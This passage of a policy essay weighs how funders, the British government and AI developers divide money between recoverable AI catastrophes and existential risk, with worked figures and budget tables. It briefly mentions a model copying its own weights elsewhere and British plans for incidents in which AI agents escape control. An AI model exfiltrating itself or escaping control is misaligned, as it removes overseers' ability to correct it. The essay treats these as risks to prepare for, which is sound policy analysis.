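The first condition isn't enough, because someone else may already be doing the work. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) lists four parts of its plan against engineered pandemics: protective equipment such as reusable respirators, buildings that resist the spread of disease, detection that works for any pathogen, and rapid medical treatments and vaccines. All four would help against a virus whether or not its designer used AI. If a new office for AI-assisted pandemics bought the same respirators as the existing pandemic office, it would duplicate that office's work. Giving the existing office more money and warning it about what new AI models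 can do would be better.

Protecting model weights is another job that two teams shouldn't do separately. The same locks and access controls keep criminals from getting a dangerous model and make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Tests of a model's hacking ability also serve both aims.

A funder can apply these conditions by listing everything a separate programme would pay for, then crossing out whatever it would fund anyway to prevent permanent loss and whatever another body already funds well. A separate programme is justified if several good projects remain and nobody is in charge of them. If only one or two remain, an existing team can take them on.

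### A national government

Governments have the strongest case for treating recoverable AI catastrophes as a separate priority. They owe protection to people alive today, already have different agencies for health, energy and security, and, unlike private funders, can order a shutdown or open a food reserve.

The British government funds several of these measures separately. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the following spending on AI security.

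| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Laboratory that uses AI to detect biological threats | £100 million |
| Disease surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65 million |
| Additional funding for the AI Security Institute | £120 million |
| Centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy | £70 million |
| "National Cyber Shield" that uses AI agents for defence | £60 million |

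About 71 per cent of the £415 million goes to biological and cyber defence, so most of the package protects against disasters that are likely to be recoverable. The AI Security Institute's share is harder to classify because its research covers cyber misuse and safeguards as well as alignment, control and societal resilience, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The extra £120 million is a large increase for the institute, since DSIT, the British science ministry, had planned to give it £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years.

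The government has also begun to plan for AI that escapes control. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes work by the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on responding to incidents involving AI agents. These incidents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for. Ministers will consider using a cyber security bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, and will look at how to identify and report near misses. These are still plans, whereas two cyber pilots have helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems.

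Nothing in the October package funds backup food or power. By the three conditions, a separate priority would add most there, because the measures differ from anything the AI Security Institute does, different departments are responsible for them, and Gruetzemacher reports that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. Britain could put one minister in charge of both the response plan and the backups, so that whoever might order a shutdown also has to prepare hospitals for it. The arrangement would be failing if, a year later, the plan specified who could disconnect a data centre but nobody had checked how long the nearest hospital could run without it.

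### A longtermist funder

A funder that gives the far future great weight will usually have a high w, so it should judge programmes mainly by their effect on permanent loss. It could still have reason to fund pandemic defence, because even a small chance of failed recovery can add as much existential risk as direct extinction does.

Coefficient Giving has separate teams for AI and biosecurity, and AI safety receives much more money. Its funding for technical AI safety research more than tripled, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. It later approved its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for an alignment organisation called Resolution. When it reported the grant, it had committed roughly the same amount to all its biosecurity work in 2026.

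The two teams need different expertise, so separate programmes make sense. But Coefficient Giving treats biosecurity as concerned with existential risk as well as recoverable disasters. When it invited biosecurity proposals in spring 2026, it wrote that AI might raise existential risk by making biological weapons easier to develop, and asked for work on both preventing and responding to engineered threats. Under the budget rule, the biosecurity team should therefore get credit for reducing permanent loss as well as for saving lives.

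The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* lists biological and cyber resilience separately from model safety. This makes work on recoverable disasters easier to see, but the list doesn't show how much money each area receives. The foundation expects to invest more than $1 billion over the next year across several programmes, not all of which concern resilience.

Beckstead gives three more reasons for a dual focus. People may be more willing to support work on smaller disasters because such disasters are more likely, society may find it easier to plan for them, and a funder may be wrong to care so much about the far future. The first reason matters more to a government, which needs votes, than to a foundation spending its own money. The third is stronger for a funder, who could set aside a fixed share of the budget for saving present lives without pretending that this is the best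 way to protect later generations.

### An AI developer

An AI developer has less need for a department devoted to recoverable catastrophes. Its decisions about how its models behave, who can use them and how fast it builds new ones affect the risk of both recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes. It does need separate goals for misuse and misalignment, because under a combined goal, progress on alignment could hide a growing danger of misuse.

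Anthropic makes this separation in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One set of goals covers safeguards against dangerous use of its models, including use within the company. Another covers alignment, which Anthropic describes as keeping models from causing harm autonomously, and a third covers policy.

Anthropic's recent training delay was meant to serve both aims. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights and improve alignment. These improvements are a better reason for the delay than the two or three days in Lifland's estimate, because they could last after training resumes.

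Outsiders can't easily tell how much a delay sets a developer back. Readers of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about that pause. One asked whether Anthropic might have finished training one group of models and moved on to refining them, as it would have done anyway. Another pointed out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Evaluators working inside the company could check both points by comparing its original training schedule and staff assignments with what happened.

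### How the division goes wrong

**Analysts can count one benefit twice.** In the example, B cuts existential risk by 0.002 points. Suppose this is entirely because about 2 per cent of the disasters it prevents would have led to permanent loss. An analyst who then takes 2 per cent of B's 0.1 points and adds another 0.002 counts the same benefit twice. The break-even w rises from 10 to about 13, so a funder whose w is 12 would wrongly choose B. The same error occurs when two teams each claim full credit for one grant to screen DNA orders. A funder can sometimes catch it by adding up the risk reductions its teams claim. If the total exceeds the original risk, someone has made a mistake, but a smaller total doesn't rule one out.

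Because of diminishing returns, a funder may do more good by splitting its budget than by giving it all to the better programme. Suppose w is 20, so A is worth 0.22 and B 0.14. Each programme costs $100 million, and a second $100 million spent on either adds half as much benefit as the first. With $200 million, the funder could get 0.33 by spending everything on A, or 0.36 by funding both.

Saeri and colleagues cite a risk management standard, ISO 31000, that recommends putting effort in proportion to expected harm. This can badly misallocate effort if nobody knows how to reduce the largest risk. It gives the best division only under special conditions, such as when each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the expected harm from every risk. A more general rule is to move money between areas until the last dollar spent in each does equal good. Coefficient Giving has traditionally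 used this rule, but its chief executive points out that some of its best grants became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or helped create an organisation, so a comparison of existing proposals would have missed them. A programme may be reaching diminishing returns if it keeps lowering its standards to spend its budget, or can't hire enough people to use the money.

A funder who already favours B can make it look better by lowering the threshold from 800 million deaths to 1 million, so that many more disasters count, while keeping w at 10. But w has to change with the size of the disaster. If a typical disaster that B prevents would kill 5 million people, extinction would kill 1,600 times as many, so w is 1,600 even for someone who counts only people alive now. B would then have to cut the chance of such disasters by about 12.8 percentage points to match A, which is more than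 the 10 per cent risk that Samotsvety estimated for a decade. A funder who favours A can instead set the threshold so high that hardly any disaster short of extinction counts, then conclude that recoverable catastrophes are too rare to matter. Writing down the threshold and w before estimating what each programme achieves makes both tricks harder, and anyone who later changes the threshold should recalculate w and both programmes' effects.
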